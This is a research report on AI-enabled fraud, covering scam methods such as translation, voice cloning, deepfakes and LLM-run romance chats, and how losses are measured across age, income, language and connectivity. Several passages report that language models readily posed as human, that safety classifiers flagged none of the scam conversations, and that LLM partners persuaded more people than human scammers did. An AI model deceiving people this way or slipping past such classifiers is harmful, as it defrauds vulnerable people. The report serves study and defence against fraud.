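# Unequal exposure to AI-enabled fraud across languages, incomes and connectivity

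## What does it mean to be more exposed to AI-enabled fraud?

AI-enabled fraud is deception for money in which artificial intelligence (AI) produces or adapts the text, voice, image, video or conversation that reaches the victim. Much of it consists of scams, in which the criminal tricks the victim into paying or handing over access to an account. Scammers mostly use the same large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and voice and image generators as everyone else, plus some grey-market versions without safeguards.

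It is not entirely clear who suffers most from AI-enabled fraud. In *Scam GPT*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025) expect AI-enhanced scams to hit already marginalised communities hardest, but they acknowledge that very little research exists on who is most vulnerable. The answer also depends on whether "hit hardest" refers to how often people lose money to scams, how much they lose, how much they get back, or how badly the loss hurts them, since a group can rank first on one of these measures and last on another.

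### What AI adds to an ordinary scam

Swartz and colleagues describe an invented but typical victim. Darryl, a 55-year-old sales manager who has recently divorced, meets Sarah on a dating site. They message regularly, and she proposes a video call, which lasts a few minutes and reassures him. Days later she mentions that she makes extra money in cryptocurrency and sends him a link to a trading app. His first investments seem to do well. When he tries to withdraw his money, the app requires him to pay $250 in taxes. He pays, but his funds stay frozen and Sarah disappears.

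None of this requires AI. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), a report on fraud networks the company had banned, divides such schemes into a ping (the first contact), a zing (stirring up enthusiasm or panic) and a sting (taking the money). Most of the networks used AI to carry out these existing methods faster and at larger scale.

Scammers first have to find a suitable target. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from Southeast Asian scam compounds, guarded sites where crime syndicates use workers, many of them trafficked, to run scams. One worker had to learn a target's job, city, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue. Operators screened for money and for signs of susceptibility such as loneliness. AI helps scammers approach the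 people they want to reach. A network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) targeted American men in their forties with medical jobs, using ChatGPT to write replies to their posts about golf. Another, probably in Nigeria, asked the chatbot how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media adverts. Choosing targets this way leads scammers towards people with savings, which is a first reason to doubt that the poorest people lose the most money.

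The person playing Sarah may not speak any language that Darryl does. Translation is the most obvious way AI helps, and OpenAI found that simple tasks like it made up most of the scammers' use of ChatGPT. A target who joined one WhatsApp investment group would have seen half a dozen members discussing their trades, but the scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that translated its chats with targets and generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

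Voice cloning uses a recording of a particular person to generate speech that sounds like them. It would add little to Darryl's case, since he has no real Sarah to compare the voice with. It matters when the scammer imitates someone the victim knows, such as a son in trouble or a kidnapped daughter. Current systems need a clip of three to ten seconds, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026). In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers of English. Listeners who heard a real voice and then its clone, with no hint that AI might be involved, thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. A second group, asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated, recognised the clones 61% of the time, compared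 with the 50% expected from guessing.

The listeners in the Barrington experiment heard only English, but voice-cloning tools now work in many more languages. *OmniVoice* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloning model from the Chinese electronics firm Xiaomi that covers more than 600 languages and that anyone can download. The team tested it in 102 languages by running its output through speech recognition and counting wrong characters. The average error rate was 4.0%, compared with 5.1% for recordings of real speakers, and it stayed under 5% even in many languages with less than ten hours of training audio. This test measures whether a machine can recognize the words, not whether a grandmother would mistake the voice for her grandson's. Nobody has run the Barrington experiment in most of these languages.

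Scammers can use video deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media showing a person saying or doing something they did not) as mass adverts or against a single target. False clips of Elon Musk promoting a trading platform, for example, drew tens of thousands of views. Swartz and colleagues describe a single-target case in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to scammers after a video call with faked executives. Darryl's few minutes with Sarah fall between these two scales. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, video calls were rare, and operators handled them with deepfake tools or a brief human stand-in.

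The largest change may be in the weeks of chat with victims. Workers in the compounds keep dozens of conversations going at once. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only made first contact and built trust, mostly from scripts. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one an LLM posing as human. The volunteers trusted the LLM more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The sample was small, and complying with a request in an experiment is very different from handing over savings, but the study gives no indication that automating the chat would make scammers less persuasive.

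As AI makes conversation cheaper, scammers can profit from targeting people with less money. To use invented figures, if a month of chat costs a syndicate $200 in labour, a target with $150 to lose isn't worth pursuing, but he is if the chat costs $2. Swartz and colleagues make the same point about cloned voices, which have made even small sums profitable to pursue. One fake kidnapping brought in $750. INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods and warns that AI agents can now plan and carry out entire campaigns. Scammers' preference for wealthy targets, which has given poorer people some protection, should therefore weaken as costs fall, though how much it has already weakened is an empirical question.

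### Exposure and burden

A person's exposure to fraud can be written as an expected loss:

expected yearly loss = contacts × chance of paying per contact × sum lost × (1 − share recovered)

Contacts are the scam attempts that reach a person in a year. Multiplying contacts by the chance that each one succeeds gives the expected number of successful scams. When this number is small, it is close to the victimisation rate, the share of a group that loses money to a scam in a given period. A rate of 5% could come from 50 contacts with a 1-in-1,000 chance each, or from five contacts with a 1-in-100 chance each, and these situations need different remedies. Burden is the expected loss divided by yearly income.

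A similar formula is already in use. BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026), from the educational arm of the Better Business Bureaus in the United States and Canada, ranks types of scam by multiplying each type's share of all reports, the share of those reports with a loss, and the median loss relative to the overall median of $93. Online purchase scams made up 28.4% of reports, and 89.3% of those included a loss, but the median loss was only $68. Investment scams made up 1.4% of reports but scored three times as high on the index because their median loss was $5,000.

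The index ranks scams, though, rather than people's exposure to them. It omits income and any money recovered, and it relies on complaints that victims chose to file. It also uses medians, which hide the worst cases. Among the top tenth of reported investment losses, the median was $82,100. Calculating an expected loss requires the average, which a few ruinous cases can dominate.

Three invented groups show how the measures come apart.

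| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share losing money to a scam each year | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Sum lost per victim | $8,000 | $500 | $300 |
| Share recovered | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Yearly income | $60,000 | $18,000 | $1,500 |
| Expected yearly loss per person | $300 | $36 | $24 |
| Burden (expected loss ÷ income) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Group A's average loss is 0.05 × $8,000 × 0.75 = $300 per member, by far the highest of the three. Scams succeed more often in B and C, at a rate of 8% in each. C has the highest burden, more than three times A's, although its members lose the fewest dollars on average. B does not rank first alone on any of these measures, but it would have the largest total loss if it had ten times as many members as A and the same number as C. Each group can therefore be the "hardest hit" on some measure, so the phrase is meaningful only when the measure is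 specified.

Averages also understate the loss to each victim. A victim in C loses $300 at once, or 20% of a year's income, while a victim in A loses $6,000 after the refund, or 10%. Hardship, the effect of the loss on a household's finances, also depends on savings, and a household living on $1,500 a year is unlikely to have much saved.

The example also shows that AI could put the poor at a greater disadvantage even if it raised every group's risk by the same proportion. If AI doubled every group's chance of paying, A's burden would rise from 0.5% to 1% and C's from 1.6% to 3.2%. The ratio between them would stay the same, but the gap would double from 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points.

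This calculation leaves out repeat losses within a year and effects on mental health. Of those who answered BBB Institute's survey, 14.7% had lost money to scams at least three times, and 28.7% said the incident had affected their mental health. The terms also depend on one another, because a scammer who expects a large sum will spend more effort on each contact.

### Three divides

The groups that people worry about differ from the better protected in language, income and connectivity.

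The language divide is the difference in how well AI systems, and the filters and warnings built with them, work across languages. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training AI, however many people speak it. Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025) compares Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but extensive documentation. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are low-resource, though researchers disagree on exactly where to draw the line. Language models generally perform worse in low-resource languages.

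The income divide is the gap in earnings and savings between households and between countries. A low income reduces exposure by limiting how much a scammer can take, but increases it by making each dollar lost a larger share of what the victim has.

The connectivity divide is the gap in access to phones, networks and affordable data. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, over 95% own a phone and 5G coverage is 86%, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). In low-income countries, the figures are 32%, 57% and 4%. A basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average national income per person in the least developed countries, against a global median of 1.2%. Poor connectivity reduces the number of fraud attempts that reach people, since a person who is offline never sees the fake Musk. But anyone with a basic phone can still take a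 call from a cloned voice and pay through mobile money. A mobile money account is run through a phone number and needs no bank and often no smartphone.

The divides in language, income and connectivity overlap, but not everyone disadvantaged by one is disadvantaged by the others. A prosperous Nairobi trader who does business in Swahili over a fast connection, for example, is disadvantaged only by language.

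### The defences between the scammer and the money

Six kinds of defence could have saved Darryl's money. Refusals by the AI model, account bans by the company that runs it, and filters on platforms and phone networks reduce the number of scam contacts. Warnings on his phone and checks by his bank reduce the chance of paying. The sixth kind, police work and refunds after he has paid, raises the share of lost money that is recovered.

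Weaknesses in successive defences compound. If each of the five defences that act before payment stops 30% of the attempts that reach it, 17% get through all five. If each stops only 20%, 33% get through, nearly twice as many. These figures are invented, and they assume that the defences fail independently. That assumption is optimistic, because a patient, friendly chat can get past several defences for the same reason.

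Gressel and colleagues found that safeguards did little early in a scam. Models from the major vendors readily posed as human, and three popular safety classifiers (models that label content as harmful or acceptable) flagged none of the romance-scam conversations, because a request to befriend someone looks harmless. Account bans do more, but they come late. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, and by its own estimate the scammers may already have dealt with hundreds of targets. Bans also can't stop scammers from using a voice model on their own computers, because there is no account to close.

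Next, platforms can remove a fake group, networks can block a call, and the phone can show a warning. A warning is useful only if the phone can display it and its owner can read it. Some people now check for scams themselves. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them, though the company has an interest in that comparison. The benefit goes to people who are online and whose language the chatbot handles well.

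A bank can question or delay an odd payment and sometimes reverse it. Swartz and colleagues point out that people without bank accounts have no such check and no card charge to dispute. Once a payment has gone through, getting the money back depends on speed and on institutions. INTERPOL runs a stop-payment mechanism, I-GRIP, and some countries have rules that require a bank, telecom firm or platform to refund victims in specified cases. Even well-placed victims can recover little. In *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI*, Gil describes the Sawyers, an Australian couple with master's degrees and long stock market experience, who clicked on an advert for a low-risk investment as they approached retirement and lost more than $2.5 million. They felt let down by both banks and governments.

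## How is AI-enabled fraud counted, and whom do the counts miss?

Nobody counts AI-enabled fraud directly, so researchers rely on four kinds of record, each covering a different part of it. Complaint data come from reports that victims file with an agency such as the FBI. They cover many cases and include considerable detail about methods, but they leave out victims who don't report. Representative surveys ask a random sample of people whether they lost money. They can be used to estimate a victimisation rate, but they find few victims and depend on what people remember and admit. Bank records cover payments by the bank's own customers, including many that victims never report to the police. Security companies count the attacks that their products detect on their clients' systems.

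Darryl, the divorced sales manager, would appear in an official count of AI-enabled fraud only if he realised that Sarah had cheated him, reported it to a federal agency, and mentioned AI in his report. The count misses some victims at every step, and it misses some kinds of victim much more often than others.

### The FBI's first count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* was the first to count AI-related complaints. The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the bureau's office for reports of online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. AI featured in 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%), which accounted for $893 million of the losses (4.3%). The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints.

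Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payments, came to $30 million, and romance scams to $19 million. Victims of family-distress calls, such as one in the cloned voice of a grandson in trouble, reported only about $5 million. The breakdown by crime type is incomplete, covering about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, but investment scams would dominate however the missing cases were distributed.

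The label "AI Related" means only that a complaint mentions AI. It may therefore be applied when a victim put money into a fake "AI trading bot", even if the scammers used no AI, and it misses victims who spent weeks chatting with a language model and never suspected it.

The FBI gives two reasons why investors in particular fail to notice that scammers are using AI. Scammers can use it to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target, and the fake endorsements from celebrities and executives look professional. The bureau also notes that losses to investment scams of all kinds exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The $8 billion total is weak evidence for this by itself, because some of those scams surely involved no AI.

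About 6% of investment complaints mentioned AI, compared with 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise and 0.4% of those about phishing (messages that pose as a real company to collect passwords or card details). Yet writing a plausible company email is one of the easiest ways for a chatbot to help a criminal, and the recipient sees no sign of AI. The count probably depends more on whether victims notice AI than on how much scammers use it.

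### Asking a random sample

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a study with the non-profit Stop Scams Alliance, does not rely on victims choosing to complain. Between 8 January and 18 February 2026, Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults from a standing panel that it recruits mainly by dialling random phone numbers. People with an email address answered online and the rest by post, so the survey could reach people who are offline.

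The funders included JPMorganChase, Navy Federal Credit Union, the American Bankers Association Foundation, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, AT&T, Somos, Meta, Match Group, Checkr.org, Feedzai, Netcraft and the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group. Several of these organisations carry scammers' messages or payments, and governments could make them refund victims. They therefore have an interest in how the problem is portrayed, although Gallup published its main questions and showed how it calculated the losses.

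Six per cent of US adults, or about 15 million people, said a scammer had personally deceived them into losing money in 2025. They lost an average of $4,371 each, or about $68 billion in total. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in losses that year to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the organisations that share complaints with it.

The $68 billion estimate has a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. Roughly 300 respondents were victims themselves, so one more person with a $300,000 loss would have raised the average loss by about $1,000 and the national total by about $15 billion. The estimate is too low because it leaves out scams against children and counts only the most costly scam in each household. It also measures losses before any refund.

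Even in a survey as large as Gallup's, only 472 respondents had a scam against anyone in their household to describe, which is too few to divide into small language communities. Gallup adjusted its sample to match the population by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity and education, but not by income or language spoken at home.

### Why one source finds 12% and the other 2%

Gallup respondents said AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of the scams they described. That is more than five times AI's share of complaints in FBI data and nearly three times its share of losses.

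The two percentages differ partly because Gallup asked about AI directly, in a list of features that a scam might have had, while the FBI depends on people to mention it. They also have different denominators. The FBI's million complaints include data breaches, threats of violence and phishing messages that cost the recipient nothing, whereas Gallup counted only cases in which somebody lost money. The people who complain to the FBI are also a small and unusual subset of victims.

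A rough calculation suggests that under-reporting explains much, but not all, of the gap between survey estimates of AI-enabled scams and the FBI's count. If 15 million adults lost money to scams and 12% of them thought AI was involved, that makes about 1.8 million people. Victims reported 7% of the scams in the survey to federal law enforcement. At that rate, around 125,000 of the 1.8 million would have reported theirs, over five times the 22,364 complaints that the FBI labelled as involving AI. The rest of the gap may come from victims who suspect AI but don't think to mention it. The calculation is uncertain because the 7% is based on only about 33 cases and victims may report AI scams at a different rate from others.

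Neither percentage measures how often scammers use AI. Gallup's respondents were guessing, as the firm acknowledges, and some may have blamed AI for the work of a skilled human. But people probably fail to notice AI much more often than they wrongly suspect it. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners often took cloned voices for real ones, even when they knew that some were fake. Translation, one of scammers' main uses of ChatGPT, is even harder to detect because the victim sees only a fluent message. The true share could be well above 12%.

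### Who reports and who doesn't

Most victims tell somebody. In Gallup's survey, 79% of scams led to at least one report, usually to a bank or other financial institution (55%) or a payment app (25%). Only 13% reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, and the share depended heavily on the sum lost:

| Sum lost | Share reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement |
|---|---|
| Under $125 | 3% |
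| $125 to $1,999 | 11% |
| $2,000 or more | 20% |

This pattern distorts any comparison between rich and poor victims, because people with little money can usually lose only small sums. Suppose that 1,000 poor people lose $100 each and 1,000 rich people lose $5,000 each, and that the two populations are the same size. At Gallup's rates, 30 of the poor victims and 200 of the rich ones would report to a federal agency. In complaint data, fraud would appear nearly seven times as common among the rich, although the true rates are equal. The rich victims' reported losses would be more than 300 times those of the poor victims, although their actual losses were 50 times as large.

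The survey's figures by loss size rest on few cases, since only 59 of the scams were reported to a federal agency, but a study with a different method also found higher complaint rates where losses were larger. The economist Devesh Raval, whose work the FTC (2025) uses in its report on older consumers, took the customer records from nine of the agency's fraud cases and checked which customers had complained, so his results don't depend on anyone's memory. He found that 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, compared with 6.7% in cases where it was higher. These rates are lower than Gallup's, perhaps because customers of a dishonest company don't always realise that it defrauded them.

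People also stay silent because they see no point in reporting or don't know where to do it. Among victims in Gallup's survey who told no one, 75% doubted that a report would get their money back and 58% were unsure where to report the fraud. Nearly two-thirds of all adults said they wouldn't know where to report a $5,000 loss.

How easy it is to report fraud also affects who is counted. Raval and fellow economist M. Grosz found that complaints rose substantially after the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, with the largest increase among older adults. Some people need someone else to file for them. Relatives, carers and other helpers submitted about 16% of the reports made directly to the FTC for people aged 80 and over. An older person who lives alone and struggles with online forms is less likely to have that help.

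Language also affects who is counted. The FTC runs its online reporting site and emails its scam alerts in English and Spanish. It also gives legal aid organisations their own link for reporting fraud, partly to strengthen its connections with people on lower incomes. In November 2025 the FBI warned, in Chinese and English, that criminals posing as US health insurers and Chinese police were targeting Chinese speakers in the United States. The bureau's annual figures break complaints down by age, place and type of crime but not by language or income, so readers cannot tell from them how many of those people complained.

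Puerto Rico, where most people speak Spanish and incomes are far below the US average, had the lowest complaint rate in the FBI's ranking of states and territories, at 129 per 100,000 people, compared with 306 in Florida. Scammers may reach fewer Puerto Ricans, or Puerto Rican victims may complain less often. Complaint data alone cannot show which, and the same problem applies to any group that rarely appears in the data.

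Bank records could fill some of the gap, since victims are about four times as likely to tell a bank as a federal agency. But according to Gallup, these reports usually don't reach the national systems that law enforcement uses to spot patterns. Bank records would also leave out people without bank accounts. A bank that sees a suspicious transfer can't tell whether a synthetic voice prompted it unless the customer noticed.

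### Estimating the missing losses

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025. In its October 2026 report to Congress, the FTC estimated their true losses at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) gives the lower figure as $13.5 billion and quotes the agency's warning that the scale of under-reporting "is not well understood", particularly for large losses.

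The FTC explained its method a year earlier, with data for 2024. It groups the reported losses by size and divides each total by the share of such losses that it assumes people report. If victims report 2% of small losses, for example, then $154 million in reports implies $154 million ÷ 0.02 = $7.7 billion in actual losses. The agency's two estimates for people of all ages work out as follows, with rounded figures:

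| Size of loss | Reported in 2024 | Low estimate (assumed share reported) | High estimate (assumed share reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | $7.7 billion (2%) | $7.7 billion (2%) |
| $1,000 to $9,999 | $0.79 billion | $11.8 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (6.7%) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion (100%) | $176 billion (6.7%) |
| Total | $12.8 billion | $31 billion | $196 billion |

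The $31 billion and $196 billion estimates differ only in how often they assume people report losses of $10,000 or more. The high estimate applies Raval's 6.7% reporting rate to these losses, although none of his nine cases had an average loss that large. The low estimate assumes that everyone reports them, which is certainly wrong.

Gallup's survey suggests a value in between. It found that people reported 20% of losses of $2,000 or more. Applying that rate to these large losses gives a total of about $79 billion for 2024, not far from Gallup's own estimate of $68 billion for 2025. The agreement is encouraging but loose. Gallup's 20% comes from a few dozen cases at most, and it includes reports to federal law enforcement that may never have reached the FTC's database.

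Estimating older people's share of the total requires another assumption, because age is optional on the form. Rijo notes that only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included it. The FTC assumes that, among people who lost similar amounts, those who leave out their age are no older or younger than those who give it. It concedes that this may underestimate older people's share. When the redesigned website led more people to state their age, the proportion of reports from older adults rose, possibly because older adults had previously been more likely to skip the question.

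Some widely quoted totals depend implicitly on such assumptions because they use a single multiplier. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) scales up the FBI's figures about sevenfold, which turns $20.9 billion into $148.2 billion and the $893 million in AI-related losses into $6.3 billion. Using the same factor throughout means assuming that victims report a $50 shopping scam and a $500,000 investment scam equally often, which both Gallup's and Raval's results contradict. The $6.3 billion is also subject to every weakness of the FBI's AI label. It is already part of the $148 billion, because the FBI attaches the label to complaints it has counted under another heading, but the federation describes it as an additional sum.

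The headline of Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) compares the $15.9 billion in reported losses with estimates of more than $500 billion a year, about 30 times as much. Scaling up complaints cannot show which figure is closer to the true total, because that depends mostly on how many people conceal very large losses, and complaint data contain no information about those people.

### Why vendor growth figures are weak evidence

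Companies that sell deepfake detection often publish dramatic growth rates. Suppose a vendor checks a million identity photos for its clients each year and finds 20 deepfakes one year and 400 the next. It can truthfully announce growth of 1,900%, though deepfakes still make up only 0.04% of the photos. The increase might reflect more crime, a better detector or a new client in an industry that criminals favour. An outsider cannot tell which without knowing how many checks the vendor ran, for whom and by what method.

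Even a sound figure of this kind would count attempts, including many that the product blocked, rather than people who lost money. The vendor also profits from alarming numbers. Its clients tend to be banks, exchanges and other firms that can afford the service, so its data describe fraud against those firms and their customers. Someone who hears a cloned voice on a basic phone and sends mobile money to the caller never goes through an identity check. Investigators can learn about a new technique from vendor figures, but not how many people it has harmed or which groups they belong to.

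## Do older people lose more?

Older Americans lose more money to fraud than younger ones, but they don't seem to lose money more often. Losses tend to be larger when the victim is over 60, and a few very large losses make up most of the total. Complaints that mention AI follow the same pattern.

### Losses by age in the FBI's data

People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints to the FBI in 2025 and reported 37% of the losses. The average loss rises with every age group:

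| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $0.07 billion | $2,100 |
| 20 to 29 | 112,069 | $0.56 billion | $5,000 |
| 30 to 39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,100 |
| 40 to 49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,700 |
| 50 to 59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |
| No age given | about 219,000 | about $4.1 billion | about $19,000 |

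About 22% of complainants gave no age. If their ages are distributed like everyone else's, people over 60 account for about 25% of complaints and 46% of losses.

People over 60 filed 3,143 (14%) of the 22,364 complaints that the FBI labelled as AI-related, but they bore $352 million (39%) of the $893 million in losses. They lost about $112,000 per complaint, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else, including people who gave no age.

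The two shares, 39% and 37%, are close, so AI-related losses are spread across age groups much as other losses are. Investment scams offer a closer comparison because they account for most AI-related losses. People over 60 bore 41% of all investment scam losses, so their share of AI-related losses is about what one would expect if AI did not affect which age groups lose money.

On average, the over-60s lose four times as much per AI-related complaint as everyone else, compared with 2.4 times as much across complaints of all kinds. The wider gap probably has more to do with younger people's AI-related complaints, many of which may involve little money, than with older people's. Children under 18, for example, filed 355 AI-related complaints and lost only $126,000 in total. People of all ages filed 1,764 AI-related complaints about extortion, with an average loss of less than $1,700. People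 in their twenties report extortion far more often than the over-60s do. The bureau doesn't break down AI-related complaints by both age and type of crime, so this explanation remains a guess.

The AI-enabled label depends on victims noticing the AI, so the 14% does not establish that older people encounter AI-enabled fraud less often. Their true share of AI-enabled losses is higher than 39% if they overlook the AI more often than younger victims do, and lower if they overlook it less often.

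### How often older people lose money

Surveys are a better guide than complaints to how often people lose money. Gallup found similar victimisation rates across age groups in 2025 and concluded that demographics in general did little to predict who had lost money. A survey by CFP Board, which certifies financial planners in the United States, found higher rates among the young. InvestmentNews' *Americans see fraud everywhere* (2026) reports that younger Americans were more confident than older ones that they could spot a scam, yet reported more financial losses and more investment fraud.

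Complaints to the FTC show a similar pattern. *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026) summarises the agency's October 2026 report to Congress. Adjusted for population, people over 60 were 14% less likely than adults aged 18 to 59 to report losing money.

Older people file many reports about scams that cost them nothing. The FTC received 469,597 fraud reports in 2025 from people who said they were 60 or over, and only about 123,000 of those reports included a loss, as Rijo notes. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding a loss when a scammer contacts them, or more inclined to report a failed attempt. If they are also more inclined to report successful scams, the 14% figure understates how much less often they lose money.

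Older people also seem to face more scam attempts. In a February 2026 poll of 1,133 US adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, those over 60 were more likely than younger adults to encounter attempts every day (AP-NORC, *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 2026). Among people who had encountered any attempts, 50% of those over 60 had seen tech-support scams, compared with 30% of those under 30, and 43% had seen fake investments or business opportunities, compared with 28%.

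If older people receive more scam attempts but don't lose money more often, they must be less likely to pay each time a scammer contacts them. But the evidence for this is weak, because respondents could count only the messages they suspected were scams. For example, a young person who believed a fake job offer was real would not have mentioned it.

One prominent survey appears to show the opposite. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), from the American membership organisation for people over 50, reports that 41% of adults aged 50 and over had been victims, compared with 35% of those aged 18 to 49. The survey, of 1,696 adults in January 2026, counted not only scams but also cases where a criminal had obtained and misused someone's sensitive information. A person whose card details a thief had copied would count even if nobody had deceived them. Gallup left out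 identity theft and card fraud unless the criminal had personally tricked the victim.

AARP also asked about a much longer period. Its fraud specialist Kathy Stokes, quoted in *Watching Your Wallet* (Vasconcelos, 2026), said the question was whether people had "ever" had money stolen or their identity misused. Older people have had more years for that to happen. If everyone had a 1% chance of becoming a victim in each year of adult life, 11% would have been victims at least once by age 30, and 41% by age 70. Equal yearly risks would therefore produce a much larger gap than AARP's six points. The small gap suggests that younger adults now face a higher yearly risk than older people did for most of their lives, or that older people have forgotten some of their early losses.

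### A few very large losses

The median loss that people over 60 reported to the FTC in 2025 was about $900, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026). The average was about $24,000 because a few people lost very large amounts. Losses of more than $100,000 made up only 6% of older adults' loss reports but 70% of the money they reported losing. The 6,769 people who reported these losses lost an average of roughly $310,000, while the other 116,000 or so lost an average of about $8,000.

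Over-60s were more than twice as likely as younger adults to report a six-figure loss, although they were less likely to report any loss at all. People of all ages report large losses more often than small ones, so this tendency would explain the difference only if older people were especially likely to report the large losses they suffer.

Six-figure losses also account for most of the recent growth in older adults' reported losses. According to the FTC, the number of older adults who reported losing less than $10,000 rose by 39% between 2020 and 2024, while the number who reported losing more than $100,000 rose by 351%, from 1,136 to 5,125. The number reporting these larger losses reached 6,769 in 2025.

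Much of this growth came too early to be attributed to AI. Older people's reported losses rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $1.6 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of that year. Losses then rose to $3.0 billion by 2025. They grew by about half a billion dollars a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. AI may have helped to sustain the increase, but the yearly totals show no obvious acceleration.

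Victims rarely get these large sums back. Older adults who reported fraud most often paid by credit card, which lets them dispute the charge, but the largest sums went by bank transfer ($1.03 billion) and cryptocurrency ($603 million), which are much harder to reverse. Almazora reports that the FTC referred 680 high-loss reports to the FBI in 2025. The FBI's recovery team could act on 200 of them, covering $18.7 million, and banks froze more than $10.8 million. Older people lost roughly $2.1 billion in six-figure cases that year. A retired person is also less likely than a 35-year-old to earn the money back.

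### Why the losses are larger

Wealth is the simplest explanation, since scammers look for people with savings. Americans typically build up savings over their working lives, and from the age of 59½ they can usually withdraw retirement savings without a tax penalty. If wealth drives the size of losses, losses should rise through working life rather than jump at an age when people become frail. The FBI's figures fit this well. The average loss per complaint is about six times as high for people in their fifties as for people in their twenties, but only 30% higher for the over-60s than for people in their fifties.

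Older people lose more per complaint even in sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images. People in their twenties filed 22,061 of these complaints and lost an average of about $330 each, while people over 60 filed 6,121 and lost about $2,400 each.

This evidence is indirect, because neither the FBI nor the FTC publishes losses by victims' wealth. A direct test would compare losses among 70-year-olds and 40-year-olds with the same savings. The figures are also all from the United States. In a country where most older people have little money of their own, or where their adult children control it, losses might not rise with age.

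Perhaps older people simply fall for more expensive types of scam. In fact, investment scams, the costliest major category, make up about 10% of both groups' complaints that the FBI assigned to a type of crime. The larger difference is in how much each age group loses to the same type of scam:

| Type of complaint | Average loss, ages 20 to 59 | Average loss, 60 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
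| Investment | $83,000 | $208,000 | 2.5 |
| Romance and false friendship | $25,000 | $57,000 | 2.3 |
| Tech support | $38,000 | $49,000 | 1.3 |
| Government impersonation | $13,000 | $48,000 | 3.6 |
| All listed types | $19,500 | $44,600 | 2.3 |

The averages in the last row are higher than those for all complaints because about a sixth of complaints fall under no listed type. If the over-60s had reported the same mix of crimes but lost only as much to each as people aged 20 to 59, their average loss would have been about $22,600. The mix of crimes accounts for about $3,100 of the $25,100 gap between the age groups, or one-eighth. The other seven-eighths comes from older people losing more to the same type of crime. The FBI's categories are broad, though, and older people may fall for costlier schemes within each one.

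Isolation is another plausible cause. Operators in the scam compounds looked for signs of loneliness, and older adults were 48% more likely than younger ones to report losing money to a romance scam in 2025. Scammers can also isolate a victim who has plenty of friends. In the typical six-figure case that Money Talks News describes, a caller posing as a bank or agency claims that the victim's savings are at risk and must be moved. The caller then forbids the victim to tell family and may coach the victim on what to tell the bank. Someone who lives alone is less likely to be interrupted. Still, the over-60s lose 2.3 times as much as younger people in romance scams, the same ratio as across all types of crime. If loneliness were the main reason for their large losses, one would expect the gap to be wider in romance scams, which exploit it most directly. The complaint data don't show who lives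 alone, so they can't settle the question.

Cognitive decline may contribute to losses among the oldest victims, though it can't explain why losses rise between the twenties and the fifties. People aged 80 and over reported a median loss of $2,000 in 2025, more than twice the median for the over-60s as a whole, even though many people that age have been spending their savings for years. When someone else filed the report for a person over 80, the median loss in 2024 was $6,000, according to the FTC. Some of those victims may have been unable to file a report or manage their money themselves. But reports filed by others involved larger losses in every age group, perhaps because relatives step in when the loss is serious.

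The oldest people's losses may also depend partly on how scammers reach them. In 2024, people over 80 lost the most to scams that began with a phone call, while older adults as a whole lost the most to scams that began on social media. Older adults' median reported loss in 2025 was $3,000 for phone scams and $599 for scams that began on social media.

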